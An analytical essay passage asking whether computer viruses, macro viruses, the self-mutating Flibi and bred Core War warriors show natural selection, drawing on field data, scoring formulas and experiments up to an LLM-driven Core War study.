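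On Core War's King of the Hill, the lowest scorer drops off the list each time somebody enters a new warrior, as corewar.info explains. One warrior that joined a hill in January 2006 survived 2,289 challenges, according to *What is Core War?*. In October 1992 Anders Ivner entered a warrior built around the first imp-ring. Morrell reports in *MY FIRST COREWAR BOOK* that it reached the top of its hill with a score of about 170 and lost only 10 percent of its battles. Under the scoring formula in Corewar Docs, that works out to about 40 percent wins and 50 percent draws. D. Nabutovsky improved the launching code and added a bombing component, reaching 195 with 2 percent losses. Soon most warriors on the hill either contained imps or worked against them. Morrell says he had "stolen and modified" several of his own examples from other players' warriors.

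The scoring explains why imp-rings became common, but not how Ivner's ring came to exist. A ring has three imps spaced about a third of the core apart, each running MOV 0, 2667. Each imp copies the instruction to the cell where the next imp is about to run. Three steps of 2,667 make 8,001, which is one cell past the start in a core of 8,000 cells, so the whole ring creeps forward. If the ring overwrites a single-process opponent, the opponent's process runs the copied instruction, moves to the next cell before the ring has filled it, and dies, whereas an ordinary imp would have left it alive.

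If a random change turned an ordinary imp's MOV 0, 1 into MOV 0, 2667, the imp would copy itself to a distant cell, step into the empty cell next to it and die. The new number and two other imps in the right places are useful only together. A person who understands the arithmetic can put all the parts together at once, but selection of one small change at a time would eliminate the altered imp.

The best early data on viruses in the field come from IBM. In *Fighting Computer Viruses* (1997), Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues used incident reports they had collected since 1990 from several hundred thousand PCs belonging to corporate customers. Only about 5 percent of known viruses ever appeared in this population, and the ten most common accounted for two thirds of all incidents. Programmers often built new viruses from key parts of old ones, so a single 20-byte pattern could identify dozens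 of related viruses.

Whole classes of virus also rose and fell in the IBM data. Until 1992, viruses that infect program files caused incidents at about the same rate as viruses that infect the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Then file viruses declined sharply while boot viruses continued to rise. Kephart and colleagues attribute this to Windows 3.1, which crashed readily when a typical file virus was present. Owners had to clean their machines, sometimes by wiping the disk, even if they never learned that a virus was responsible. Boot viruses tended to coexist with Windows 3.1, but they collapsed when Windows 95 began warning users about most changes to the boot sector.

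This is persuasive evidence of selection because boot viruses dominated the incident reports from late 1992 to late 1995 even though programmers had written far fewer of them than file viruses. At the time of the article, about 5 percent of known viruses infected boot sectors and about 85 percent infected files. The Windows 3.1 explanation is still an inference from timing, since no one ran the same viruses with and without it across a comparable population.

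Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou (2012), in *On the Evolution of Malware Species*, studied a longer period, from July 1993 to June 2010. They used the archives of the WildList, a regular list of viruses and other malicious programs that participants had reported in circulation. They grouped the entries into families by name and found that a few families had come to dominate.

| Share of WildList entries | July 1993 | January 2010 |
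|---|---|---|
| Three largest families | 24.04% | 40.81% |
| Five largest families | 28.85% | 58.77% |
| Ten largest families | 38.46% | 77.42% |

Vlachos and colleagues describe this in Darwinian terms: a small group of viruses able to "mutate and adapt" causes most of the trouble. But the mutations are mostly new versions written by programmers, and Vlachos and colleagues themselves conclude that virus writing had become a professional activity in which a well-maintained program is worth extending.

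We can't tell from the figures how much of the change is due to selection. Suppose every new virus has a one in ten chance of spreading far enough to be listed. A family with 500 releases will then have about 50 entries, and ten unrelated viruses will have about one between them. The large family dominates the list even though its members are no better at surviving. To rule this out, we'd need to know how many versions of each family failed to reach the list. The WildList also doesn't count infections, so a virus with one entry may have infected more machines than a family with fifty.

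Heredity is easier to establish. In *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected the source code of 6,032 malicious programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 20 programs that reused the most code from the worm Mydoom, 10 contained the same two kinds of programming flaw. Only 6.0 percent of all the C and C++ programs in the collection contained both. Shared flaws are good evidence of copying, because two authors might independently think of the same useful feature, but neither would include the same mistake on purpose. Since all of this code was published on one site, the finding shows what programmers reuse but not which programs spread.

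Malware family trees overlap because malware writers borrow code from unrelated programs as well as revising their own. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, found many stretches of code shared across different families in a collection of 456 samples. *Malware Lineage in the Wild* (2017) reconstructed which version descended from which in ten families, and tested the method on 13 harmless programs. Ordinary software also has lineages, and a word processor descends from its previous version whether or not any rival version has died out. A claim of selection therefore needs evidence about survival as well as a record of descent.

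A clear pattern of survival may arise without any lineage changing. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares the history of malicious software to the way grasses, shrubs and trees replace one another on cleared land. It attributes the succession of malware to changes in the environment, competition and the response of antivirus companies. Trees can replace shrubs without either having evolved, and Windows 3.1 could similarly make boot viruses common without altering their code.

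The objection to Spafford is therefore right about which designs become common, but it explains much less well where designs come from. The computer scientist Maneesh Agrawala, in Studio 360's *Our Computers, Our Viruses, Our Selves*, says that developers learn from experience and alter their programs, which makes the process "more similar to intelligent design than to natural selection". He overstates his case by adding that computer code never mutates, but he is right that programmers are the main source of new features. A programmer who sees scanners catching a virus can work out why and write a stealth routine before any virus with such a routine has survived a scan.

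Foresight doesn't explain everything that later happens to a design, though. Programmers who wrote boot viruses in the 1980s chose the boot sector without knowing how Windows 3.1 would behave, but according to Kephart and colleagues, boot viruses outlasted file viruses after 1992 because of that choice. Selection also affects what programmers write next, because they can only copy what is still around. Nabutovsky started from the imp-ring because Ivner's warrior was at the top of the hill, and he would probably have started from something else if it had lost its first hundred battles.

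## Viruses that changed without a programmer

Spafford wrote in 1994, before macro viruses existed, that programmers were behind every change to viruses. Concept, the first macro virus, was released in June 1995. By early 1997, macro viruses held three of the top five places on the infection list of the trade journal *Virus Bulletin*, according to *The Macro Virus infestation is slowly spreading to the latest version*.

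A macro virus consists of one or more macros, which are scripts that automate tasks in an office program. In Microsoft Word, most of these viruses first copied themselves from an infected document into the global template, a file that Word loads whenever it starts, and from there into other documents. Word sometimes damaged macros while copying them, and many of the damaged viruses kept spreading.

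### Brittle and tolerant code

Ray's point that machine code is brittle applies especially to viruses written in it, which are so compact that nearly every byte has to be right. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, David Chess of IBM compares such code to an eggshell, which hardly bends before it breaks, and macro viruses to a lump of clay.

Chess knew of exceptions, such as the Frodo virus, which has a bug that occasionally corrupts a small part of its own code. The damage is in the payload, which rarely runs, so the virus spreads as usual. When the corrupted payload does run, it freezes the computer instead of overwriting a vital part of the hard disk.

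Vesselin Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, gives several reasons why macros tolerate damage. A damaged line does no harm unless Word tries to run it. Many virus writers also set Word to ignore errors, so it skipped any lines that made no sense. The commands that do the copying take up only a few lines, which random damage will probably miss. Virus writers also often pasted the copying code into several macros, which let the virus survive the loss of one. Bontchev suspects they did this out of laziness, since pasting was easier than writing one shared routine. If he is right, the duplicates helped these viruses persist even though nobody added them for that purpose.

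### Damaged copies that still spread

The NPAD virus has about 100 lines of code, and roughly half of them belong to a payload that rarely runs. A fault that corrupts one random line therefore has about an even chance of leaving the spreading code intact. Chess reports more than 70 variants of NPAD, almost all of which arose through simple corruption.

By October 1999 there were about 200 versions of the virus, and Igor Muttik (1999), in *Macro Viruses*, attributes every one except the original to corruption. He traces the corruption to faulty copying routines in Word 6.0. If something interrupted the copying, such as the user removing a floppy disk too soon, Word wrote a partly garbled macro without warning. Muttik says this was the main source of new macro viruses in 1997 and 1998.

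When a damaged copy of NPAD spread, the next copy normally contained the same damage, a kind of inheritance that polymorphic viruses lack. NPAD thus had variation and heredity, two of the three things that natural selection requires, and contrary to Spafford's claim, no programmer supplied the variation.

The figure of 200 exaggerates how much NPAD changed. Bontchev writes in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* that antivirus researchers treat two viruses as different if a single bit differs in the parts meant to stay the same. Much of the damage to NPAD must have been in lines that rarely ran, so many of its variants probably behaved alike.

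The later version of Word in Office 97 rarely corrupted macros, and its users became the most common source of new variants, though they hadn't planned to create any. Word included an editor in which anyone could alter a macro, and Muttik notes that most viruses still spread after a user altered them, even if the user was trying to disable them. Users could also unintentionally create a variant of the older Johnny virus. One of its macros, vGojohnny, contains only a comment from the author. A user who finds the name suspicious and deletes that macro leaves a working virus behind, and scanners that look for vGojohnny may then miss it.

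### Viruses that lost or gained macros

The original Rapi virus puts seven macros into each document it infects. Because of a bug, it fails to copy some of them when the user chooses Save instead of Save As. The smaller virus still spreads, but it almost immediately loses more macros until it stabilises at three per document. Bontchev, who describes these stages, credits Chess with discovering the problem. In the November 1999 instalment of *Macro Viruses*, Muttik calls such reduced viruses "devolved" and adds that some can no longer replicate.

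The three-macro version of Rapi could have become common without spreading better than the original. If 30 percent of the original's copies come out in the reduced form and every version leaves the same number of copies, the original's share falls from 100 percent to 0.7^10, or just under 3 percent, after ten rounds. In the Price equation, this whole change belongs to the transmission term. Rapi lost macros when it was copied and could not regain them, which is enough to explain the trend.

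Bontchev's account of Rapi also shows how a single corrupted macro can add three viruses to a scanner's database. One of Rapi's macros is large, does not help the virus replicate and survives both rounds of losses. If corruption alters that macro in the original version, the two reduced versions will contain the alteration too.

The DZT virus consists of two macros, and each can spread without the other. Antivirus programs sometimes separated them by mistake. Bontchev describes a computer that already had the Concept virus when DZT arrived. One of DZT's macros had the same name as one of Concept's and overwrote it. The owner then ran an antivirus program that recognised Concept but not DZT. The program identified macros by name, so it deleted that DZT macro along with Concept's remaining macros. The other DZT macro kept spreading, and researchers named it DZT.B.

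Macros could also move from one virus to another. Word copied macros by name, so if another macro with the same name had replaced one of a virus's own, the virus would copy the replacement with its other macros. Antivirus researchers called this snatching. For example, some variants of the Showoff virus contain a macro that began as part of the Rapi virus. Muttik calls viruses that acquire each other's macros "mated". Some of these combinations replicated well. Others stopped working in Office 97 because both viruses had a function with the same name.

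Viruses picked up harmless macros in the same way, including those of ScanProt, a tool that Microsoft had released against the Concept virus. The Cebu virus copied every macro it found in a document because its author hadn't bothered to limit it to its own. One of Bontchev's customers downloaded ScanProt to get rid of Cebu, and Cebu soon copied ScanProt's macros into all his documents.

In a comparable but unconfirmed story, two Macintosh virus strains combined and left mostly sterile offspring. *VIRUS REPORT nVIR* names several strains of the Macintosh virus nVIR, including nVIR A and nVIR B, but their existence doesn't show that they ever combined.

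### Whether any change helped a virus to spread

There is good evidence that viruses changed by accident and passed the changes on, but evidence that a variant became more common because of its change is much harder to find. Chess discusses two hypothetical ways this could happen. In one, a popular antivirus program detects only one of DZT's two macros. If an accident destroys that macro on some computer, the remaining macro will escape detection and should spread more successfully than the complete virus until the program's makers update it to detect that macro too.

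Chess's other example is an imaginary virus with one macro that spreads it and another that shows a silly message whenever somebody closes a document in March. People who see the message install antivirus software, and most copies of the virus disappear. But in February, one user had already installed an innocent set of macros, one of which overwrote the message macro. The virus on that computer spreads without showing the message, so it survives March. If this happened, it would be what Chess calls "a crude case of natural selection".

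To demonstrate such a case, researchers would need dated samples showing that the silent version descended from the original, and counts of both versions over several months. The invented figures below show what these counts might look like.

| Infected computers | End of February | End of March | End of April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the message | 1,000 | 200 | 240 |
| Silent version | 100 | 120 | 144 |

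Suppose the original loses 80 percent of its copies in March while the silent version grows by 20 percent, and both grow by 20 percent in April. This would suggest that the message caused the original's losses, because a silent version that was merely on busier networks should have grown faster in April too. The same pattern would have to appear in several separate groups of computers, since one company's clean-up in March could explain a single result.

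Researchers would have to inspect a random sample of computers to get these counts. Ordinary incident reports would be a poor source because they depend on somebody noticing the virus, and the message makes people notice. Reports of the original would jump in March just as it was dying out, while the silent version would go unreported. The figures from Chess and Muttik can't be used instead because they are for variants, not infected computers.

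Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a real case that partly resembles Chess's examples, a variant of the CIH virus that arose when random corruption altered a nonessential part of its code. The variant could still replicate, and most scanners missed it. It would have had an advantage on any computer whose scanner recognised only the original. Iliopoulos and colleagues don't say how far either version spread, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

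The best example is Wazzu, a virus that moved words around in documents and sometimes inserted its own name. Word 97 used a new macro language and automatically translated macros in older documents. Microsoft blocked the released version from translating the most common viruses, including Wazzu, but the test versions had no such block. Somebody apparently opened an infected document in a test version and saved it. *The Macro Virus infestation is slowly spreading to the latest version* reports the discovery of the translated virus in a document on Microsoft's website in February 1997, weeks after the release.

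The old Wazzu couldn't run in Word 97, and the released version of Word 97 wouldn't translate it. We don't need infection counts to see that the translation made the difference on those computers, because only the translated Wazzu could run there and spread. The translation also gave Wazzu some protection from antivirus software. Bontchev says the new code was so different from the old that antivirus companies had to redesign their products to deal with Word 97 documents.

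It is less clear how much Wazzu gained from being translated. The web page that reported the discovery says the translated virus was infecting computers all over the world, but also that none of the three known Word 97 viruses was common. According to Bontchev, only five translated viruses were reliably in circulation by June 1998. Wazzu is also a poor example of evolution by small copying errors, because the translator converted the whole virus in one step. Programmers at Microsoft had built the translator to keep old macros working. They hadn't meant it to work on Wazzu, but it did so more because of their skill than by chance.

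Chess expected the most important new viruses to be written on purpose, and the history of the CAP virus supports him. A 14-year-old boy in Venezuela wrote it, and it spread around the world within weeks. Bontchev credits its success partly to its working in every language version of Word, which its author intended, and partly to how hard it was for antivirus programs to remove. CAP also picked up some macros and lost others, in so many combinations that Bontchev stopped treating the variants as separate viruses. He doesn't credit these accidental changes for its spread.

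### A proposal for viruses that evolve

All these changes happened to viruses whose authors hadn't planned for them. In 2008 Iliopoulos and colleagues considered what might happen if somebody designed a virus to evolve. They argued about what is possible, without building such a virus or running any experiments.

Every copy of a polymorphic virus does the same things, so antivirus software that watches for suspicious behaviour can catch them all. If some copies behaved differently and passed the difference on, the software might catch most copies but miss a few, which would then multiply.

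The main obstacle is that most small changes to a program's code break it. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite research on digital organisms suggesting that a population needs between 10 and 40 percent of mutations to be harmless if it is to evolve well. Harmless mutations matter because a useful change often depends on earlier ones that do nothing by themselves. The machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of a program. The proposed virus would therefore add whole pieces of working code it found on the computer instead of changing single bytes. These additions would usually be harmless and very occasionally useful.

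Iliopoulos and colleagues also argue that computer viruses would have enough time to evolve. In one experiment, bacteria needed about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they say a computer virus could go through that many in weeks. Doing so in three weeks would require a new generation every 58 seconds, which a program that copies itself within one machine can manage. A virus that has to wait for people to exchange documents might take a day per generation, and would then need 86 years.

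The part of the virus that produces the changes might not itself survive. Most changes are useless or harmful, so a copy that had lost this part would leave more working offspring, at least in the short run. The paper discusses how the part might escape detection but doesn't address this problem.

### Flibi

Thomas Sperl took up the idea in 2010. In *Imitation of Life* (Sperl, 2011), he describes what he believed to be the first system for artificial evolution that ran directly on Windows. He considered natural copying errors on a modern computer too rare to matter, so his programs had to introduce errors themselves. To make the programs less likely to break when mutated, he wrote them in a code that a small routine translates into machine instructions. Many byte values stand for the same instruction, just as several DNA triplets stand for the same amino acid, so some mutations have no effect.

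Antivirus researchers named the resulting virus W32/Flibi. Peter Ferrie (2011), in *Flibi night*, reports that whenever Flibi makes a new copy, each byte has a 0.02 percent chance that one of its bits will flip. In a file of 5,000 bytes, that is one flip per copy on average. The chance that a copy escapes all flips is

(1 − 0.0002)^5,000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 percent. Flibi also has a 20 percent chance per run of deleting up to 32 bytes, which brings the share of copies that escape both down to about 29 percent. A third kind of mutation, which swaps neighbouring blocks of code, lowers it a little further. Larger files fare much worse. At the same rate of flips, only 1.7 percent of copies of a 20,480-byte file would escape them.

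Ferrie says these mutations are often lethal, partly because they can damage the section of the file containing the information Windows needs to run it. In *Flibi: reloaded* (Ferrie, 2011), he finds the translating routine is still a weak point in a later version. It is ordinary machine code, and mutations in it often kill the program.

Some mutated copies survive, and Sperl's measurements allow a rough estimate of how many. He tested a 20,480-byte program that could make three copies of itself to find the highest mutation rate its population could withstand. At that rate, between 84.5 and 89.7 percent of copies contained at least one flipped bit, so each parent left only 0.3 to 0.5 exact copies on average. A population needs one working copy per parent to hold steady, so between a fifth and a quarter of the mutated copies must also have worked, or more if some exact copies failed.

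The limit was about one flip per 10,000 bytes, and Flibi's rate is twice as high. A program of that size that made only three copies would die out at Flibi's rate, but one that made many more might survive.

Ferrie expected the random deletions to eventually reduce Flibi to the minimum code needed for copying. Its descendants might survive, but most of the original code would be gone. He thought it more likely that antivirus software would wipe Flibi out before it had changed much. Neither *Flibi night* nor *Flibi: reloaded* reports any adaptation in the field. Despite its title, *Flibi: evolution* (Ferrie, 2011) is about how Ferrie himself could replace some of Flibi's instructions with equivalent ones.

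*Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2011) describes closed experiments in which Sperl saw something like adaptation. In his first long run, he stopped an early version of the program after hundreds of generations and found that all the files were identical. A mutation had disabled the instruction that flipped bits in one program, and that program's descendants had replaced all the others.

Each program could make five copies, with chances of 90, 90, 90, 75 and 68 percent of containing at least one mutation. A parent therefore left an average of 0.87 exact copies, and many of the mutated copies were defective. A program that had lost the ability to mutate left five exact copies. Sperl reports only one such run, but it is good evidence of selection by copying because he identified both the change and why it helped. It also bears out the worry about the 2008 proposal, since selection removed the feature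 that was supposed to make further evolution possible.

Sperl responded by adding a separate program, which he called a guard, to delete copies that were identical to others. This gave mutated copies a better chance of surviving. After what he guessed were 400 to 600 generations, he compared 100 of the surviving files with their ancestor and found an average of 192 mutations in each. Of the mutations he recorded, 153 were in every file. These may not have been useful, since the files would share them anyway if they all descended from one recent ancestor that had them, and many were in parts of the file that the program never used. Sperl analysed two mutations in working parts. One had no effect, and the other allowed three extra characters in the names of new files, which seemed to make no difference to survival.

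In a later run, reported in *Imitation of Life*, a mutation appeared after about seven and a half hours that let some of the programs largely evade the guard. Sperl took this as a sign that such programs can get past controls very quickly. But he never worked out what the mutation had changed, because that would have required disassembling the mutated code, so we don't know how these programs got past the guard.

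## Core War programs evolved on a set score

Sperl bred his programs on ordinary Windows machines, where he often couldn't tell what a mutation had done or why it had spread. Both are easier to find out in Core War because its programs, called warriors, are short enough to read, the simulator can repeat a battle many times, and the experimenter chooses the score used to select warriors for reproduction.

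Most of these experiments use a genetic algorithm, which fills each generation with altered copies of the high-scoring warriors from the previous one. Mutation changes part of an instruction at random, and crossover splices together pieces of two parents. The algorithm does the copying, so a warrior can leave thousands of descendants without containing any instructions for copying itself.

### What a tie is worth

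Many experimenters score their warriors as tournaments do, with 3 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An attacker that wins a share w of its battles and loses the rest averages 3w points per battle, while a warrior that does nothing and ties every battle averages 1. The attacker therefore scores higher only if it wins more than a third of its battles. If it wins 30 percent, it averages 0.9 points, and the genetic algorithm will favour the passive warrior.

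The bar depends on what the experimenter pays for a tie.

| Points for a tie | Average for a warrior that always ties | Wins an attacker needs if it loses all its other battles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | More than 0% |
| 1 | 1 | More than 33.3% |
| 2 | 2 | More than 66.7% |
| 3 | 3 | It can never do better |

If ties scored no points, a warrior that only stayed alive would leave no more descendants than one that crashed on its first turn. Staying alive would still help an attacker, since a dead warrior can't win.

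Real attackers also tie some of their battles. Suppose a mutation adds an attack to a warrior that always ties. The attack turns a share p of the ties into wins, and a share q into losses because it sometimes damages the warrior's own code. Each new win gains 2 points and each new loss loses 1, so the average score changes by 2p − q. An attack that turns 2 percent of ties into wins and 5 percent into losses lowers the score, and selection removes it. This matters because newly evolved attacks are usually poor.

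### Random code against human-written opponents

In *Core Wars Genetics*, Perry (1991) tried to evolve attackers from random code. Each generation had 1,000 warriors of up to 64 instructions. They all fought the same human-written opponents from past tournaments, under the usual scoring. The top tenth became parents, and the higher scorers among them were more likely to breed.

After copying each instruction, Perry's algorithm had a 25 percent chance of switching to the other parent and a 0.05 percent chance of flipping one of the instruction's 40 bits. A warrior of the maximum length would therefore average about 16 crossovers but only 0.032 mutations, or about one mutation in every thirty warriors. Nearly all the novelty must have come from rearranging instructions that were already in the random first generation.

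The results below are from a typical run. A warrior survives a battle if it wins or ties, so the "Survived" column is the sum of the win and tie percentages.

| Generation | Won | Tied | Survived | Wins against QUARTER2 | Wins against WANG1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 4.65% | 4.85% | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.86% | 8.65% | 13.51% | 59 | 5 |
| 4 | 11.2% | 8.68% | 19.88% | 258 | 19 |
| 6 | 17.6% | 4.92% | 22.52% | 401 | 28 |
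| 7 | 8.5% | 12.3% | 20.8% | 420 | 22 |
| 8 | 20.96% | 5.38% | 26.34% | 480 | 23 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 4.88% | 25.98% | 549 | 24 |

Survival rose from about 5 percent of battles to 26 percent. Almost all of the increase came from wins, and the share of ties ended close to where it began. In this run, persistence evolved as a by-product of killing opponents, which scored three times as many points as a tie.

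Much of the progress was against one weak opponent. The last generation's warriors beat QUARTER2 549 times but WANG1, a tournament finalist, only 24 times. Perry also changed some of the other opponents between generations, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. In generation 7, the share of wins halved although the results against QUARTER2 and WANG1 barely changed. Perry took such swings between wins and ties as a sign that attack and survival compete, because any attack can backfire. He may be right, but changing the opponents could also cause such swings.

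Perry also took a sixth-generation and a tenth-generation warrior from an early run and entered them in the 1990 International Core Wars Tournament. These evolved programs came 12th and 16th of 26 finalists, ahead of programs that people had written to win. The tournament may not have been an independent test, though, because several of the programs he used as breeding opponents, including WANG1, also competed in it.

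Perry watched the battles on screen and saw several ways of surviving. Some warriors bombed their way through memory. Others ran a single instruction in an endless loop, which Perry considered more a way to survive than to attack. Others split off processes to arbitrary places in memory, where they might start running the opponent's code. The most elaborate kind, which bombed with imps and killed them when they came round to its own code, died out within a few generations. Perry suggests that constant crossover broke it up or that it wasn't very effective, but he had no family trees to show which explanation was right.

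Perry worried that fixed human opponents gave evolution an artificial goal, so he tried a version without them. He arranged 900 warriors in a 30-by-30 grid whose edges wrapped around. Each warrior fought its eight neighbours, and parents came from the same neighbourhood. Some survival and attack strategies still evolved, but progress was much less steady, and he had no figures ready when he wrote. He points out that the comparison is flawed because any warrior that scored at all in the grid had a chance to reproduce, whereas only the top tenth did in the main experiment. Weaker selection might have slowed progress regardless of the opponents.

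Andersen later wrote that Perry bred a single generation from hand-written warriors. That doesn't match Perry's own account of these runs, though it is closer to his account of a pilot whose warriors finished near the bottom of the 1989 tournament.

### Why the Garden's warriors often settled for survival

Andersen's system, the Garden, could run hundreds of generations, which let him compare different kinds of opponent. He could test warriors against a fixed set of mostly human-written programs, against one another, or against a small hill of the best warriors bred so far.

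When the warriors fought only one another, they often got no further than repeating one instruction. In one case, Andersen bred 100 warriors for 88 generations over four days, and the best was completely stable and almost harmless.

In the early generations, most random programs soon run into an instruction that kills them, so a warrior that merely stays alive outscores nearly all the others. Its descendants take over, and almost every battle is then a tie. A new attack now has to satisfy 2p > q against opponents that don't run into fatal instructions on their own.

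At least one strategy scores higher than endless looping. Morrell reports that Dwarf, the four-instruction bomber, wins 25 percent of its battles against a program that only waits, and ties the rest. That earns Dwarf 1.5 points a battle, while two waiting programs earn 1 each when they fight. A complete Dwarf that appeared in a population of loopers would therefore spread. But Dwarf's instructions work only as a set, so selection doesn't reward a partial Dwarf, and the population stays stuck on looping.

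Andersen found two ways to get evolution going. One was to add addressing modes that change an address each time an instruction uses it, which let a warrior bomb successive cells with a much simpler loop. With these modes, a population of only 50 produced a bomber in the first generation. The winner of the second generation was a one-instruction loop, and by the third a warrior combined stable looping with bombing. The run took about ten minutes.

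The other way was to bring in outside opponents. Good human-written warriors find and kill a program that sits still, so looping scored few points, and sophisticated attacks evolved even without the extra addressing modes. The scoring rule was the same in both cases. The points for a tie determine how much a warrior gains by surviving, but the opponents determine how easily a passive warrior can collect those points, and the language determines how many changes separate it from a useful attack.

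Andersen's loopers are good evidence that survival behaviour can arise without anyone writing it. A single looping instruction could easily appear by luck, but loops took over run after run because his score rewarded exactly this behaviour. The loop is about as far from a self-preservation drive as surviving code can be. It has no plasticity and runs the same way whether the core is empty or an opponent's bombs are landing in the next cell.

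Most of the evolved warriors that did attack were bombers or papers, the self-copying type. Andersen prints an early bomber of ten instructions, only three of which matter to how it works. Anyone reading it for signs of purpose would have to ignore the other seven. Useless code doesn't prove that a program evolved, because human players add dummy instructions as decoys, but these seven were not added as decoys. Twenty generations later, the bomber's loop was tighter and it bombed much faster.

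In almost all of the Garden's runs, a mutation rarely killed a warrior outright and usually just lowered its score, which bears on Ray's claim that Redcode is brittle. Andersen thinks this tolerance is probably a result of the loops that evolved, which relied on splitting into several processes. He adds that opponents attack by changing a warrior's code, so a warrior that tolerates mutations should also tolerate some attacks. That would make the tolerance a case of selected persistence. But some of it was designed, because Andersen had encoded the instructions so that changing any one bit always gave another valid instruction. In Perry's encoding, by contrast, only ten of the sixteen possible commands were legal.

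Andersen compared evolved warriors with human-written ones using the Wilkies benchmark, in which a warrior fights 100 battles against each of 12 selected opponents. The average score per opponent can range from 0 to 300, and a warrior that tied every battle would get 100. Most decent human-written warriors scored above 100, but by 2001 no evolved warrior had.

| Warrior | Wilkies score |
|---|---|
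| Best of 100 bred against one another for four days | 4.5 |
| Bred against one another with the extra addressing modes, third generation | 14 |
| Bred only to fight Rave | 57 |
| Hypothetical warrior that ties every battle | 100 |

The completely stable warrior scored 4.5. It could run forever if left alone, but the benchmark opponents killed it in nearly every battle. Persistence that evolves among harmless neighbours may help a program very little in other environments.

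Rave is an advanced human-written warrior that searches for its opponent before attacking. It beat nearly all of Andersen's other evolved warriors in 80 to 100 percent of battles. The warrior evolved to fight Rave, also from random code, won 50 percent of their battles and tied 30 percent, averaging 1.8 points a battle. This warrior bombed in a pattern suited to finding Rave and had adapted to the length of Rave's code. Against the benchmark's opponents, it averaged only 0.57 points.

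The way variants were produced had surprisingly little effect on the results. For about three weeks, a bug in Andersen's mutation routine destroyed nearly every child not produced by crossover, about two thirds of all children. The population still reached about 110 on his own benchmark, compared with 120 after he fixed the bug. Reasonable changes to the mutation rate made less difference than chance variation between runs.

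### Evolved warriors that beat human players

When Andersen wrote, no purely evolved warrior could hold even the lowest place on the standard King of the Hill lists. In August 2003 Barkley Vowk, posting as bvowk (2003), announced that one of his had entered in 16th place. The warrior was a paper, a type that copies itself, and evolving it took roughly 30 billion tries over nearly three months on an average of about eight computers.

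Vowk posted the percentages of wins, losses and ties for all 20 warriors on the list and for the one his warrior had pushed off it. His warrior won 23 percent of its battles, lost 18 percent and tied 59 percent, so almost half of its 129 points came from ties. Anyone can use these figures to rescore the same battles under other rules.

| Points for a tie | Vowk's warrior | Ikarus, the warrior it pushed off | Rank of Vowk's warrior among the 21 |
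|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 111 | 20th |
| 1 | 128 | 125 | 16th |
| 3 | 246 | 153 | Joint 2nd |

(The middle row gives 128 instead of 129 because the percentages are rounded.) The warrior ranks near the bottom of the list, in the middle or near the top, depending on how many points a tie earns. If the hill had used another scoring rule, Vowk's computers would have evolved a different warrior.

A later warrior of his, Machines Will Rule, entered the same hill in second place, according to Fizmo's *Evolver rules the 94nop*. *Corewar Evolver*, on corewar.info, credits RedRace, a program written by another player, David Hillis, with the first tournament win by an evolved warrior.

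Evolution has done best on smaller hills, which have fewer possible programs to search. On a "tiny" hill a warrior has at most 20 instructions. Corno, Sanchez Sanchez and Squillero (2005), in *Evolving assembly programs*, report the first machine-written champions of all four main tiny hills. One of them, White Noise, became champion of the hardest of the four in August 2004. It held the title for nine months and beat more than 70 human-written challengers, even though, as Corno and colleagues note, anyone could read its source code and look for weaknesses.

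The breeding program that produced White Noise could also take in existing code. If a person had written that code, the resulting warrior would be partly designed, and whether a given feature was designed or evolved would depend on where its code came from.

Corno and colleagues had earlier compared ways of choosing opponents in *Exploiting co-evolution and a modified island model to climb the Core War* (2003), and found that letting warriors evolve against one another was essential at the beginning but could mislead the search later. This seems at odds with Andersen's trouble getting coevolving populations past bare survival. The difference may arise because random warriors can beat one another but nearly all lose to expert opponents, which leaves selection no differences to act on. Perry's weak QUARTER2 would also have given random warriors an opponent that some could beat.

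Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero (2006) report in *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* that the same breeding tool independently arrived at the structure of the reigning champion on a "nano" hill, where a warrior has at most five instructions. The tool also found a self-modifying strategy that they describe as completely new. The match with the champion is a real example of the problem with short code: two programs can share a structure without either descending from the other.

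### Digital Red Queen

In January 2026, researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI replaced random mutation with a large language model, a text-trained system that can write and edit programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that organisms must keep adapting just to hold their own against others that are also adapting.

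The experiment begins with one warrior. In the first round the system evolves a second warrior to defeat it. In the next round it evolves a third to defeat both of these, and so on. Earlier champions stay as they are. Each round works as follows:

1. The system keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many processes they start and how much of the core they use. Each square holds only the best warrior of its kind, which stops one early success from crowding out everything else.
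2. It picks a warrior from the grid at random and gives the code to the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, with the instruction to change it in ways that could improve its performance.
3. It runs the altered warrior in battles against the earlier champions.
4. If the altered warrior scores higher than the one in its square, or the square is empty, it takes the place.

The score, or fitness, of warrior i is

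Σ (N / T) × Aᵢ(t) / (A₁(t) + … + A_N(t))

where the sum runs over every timestep t from 1 to T, N is the number of warriors in the battle, and Aᵢ(t) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step t and 0 if it is dead. In other words, each step has N / T points to give away, and the warriors still alive share them equally. A battle lasts up to 80,000 steps.

If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1. If one dies after a fraction d of the battle, it gets d and the other gets 2 − d. A kill at the start therefore earns nearly 2, one at halfway earns 1.5, and one in the last few steps earns hardly more than a tie. An attacker that either wins or dies at once has to win more than half its battles to outscore a warrior that always ties, whereas under tournament scoring it needs to win just over a third. So in a duel this formula rewards bare survival more than the rule that Perry and Andersen used.

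The set score also gives points to warriors that lose. One that dies after 60,000 steps gets 0.75, whereas a tournament would give it nothing. Each extra 1,000 steps a losing warrior survives adds 0.0125 points, which may be enough for selection to keep the change that helped it last longer.

In larger battles, the formula rewards being among the few left alive, whoever did the killing. If one of three warriors kills another at halfway while the third does nothing, the victim gets 0.5 and the other two get 1.25 each. The reward for killing every opponent also grows as opponents accumulate. In a battle of eleven, a warrior that killed the other ten at once would get nearly 11.

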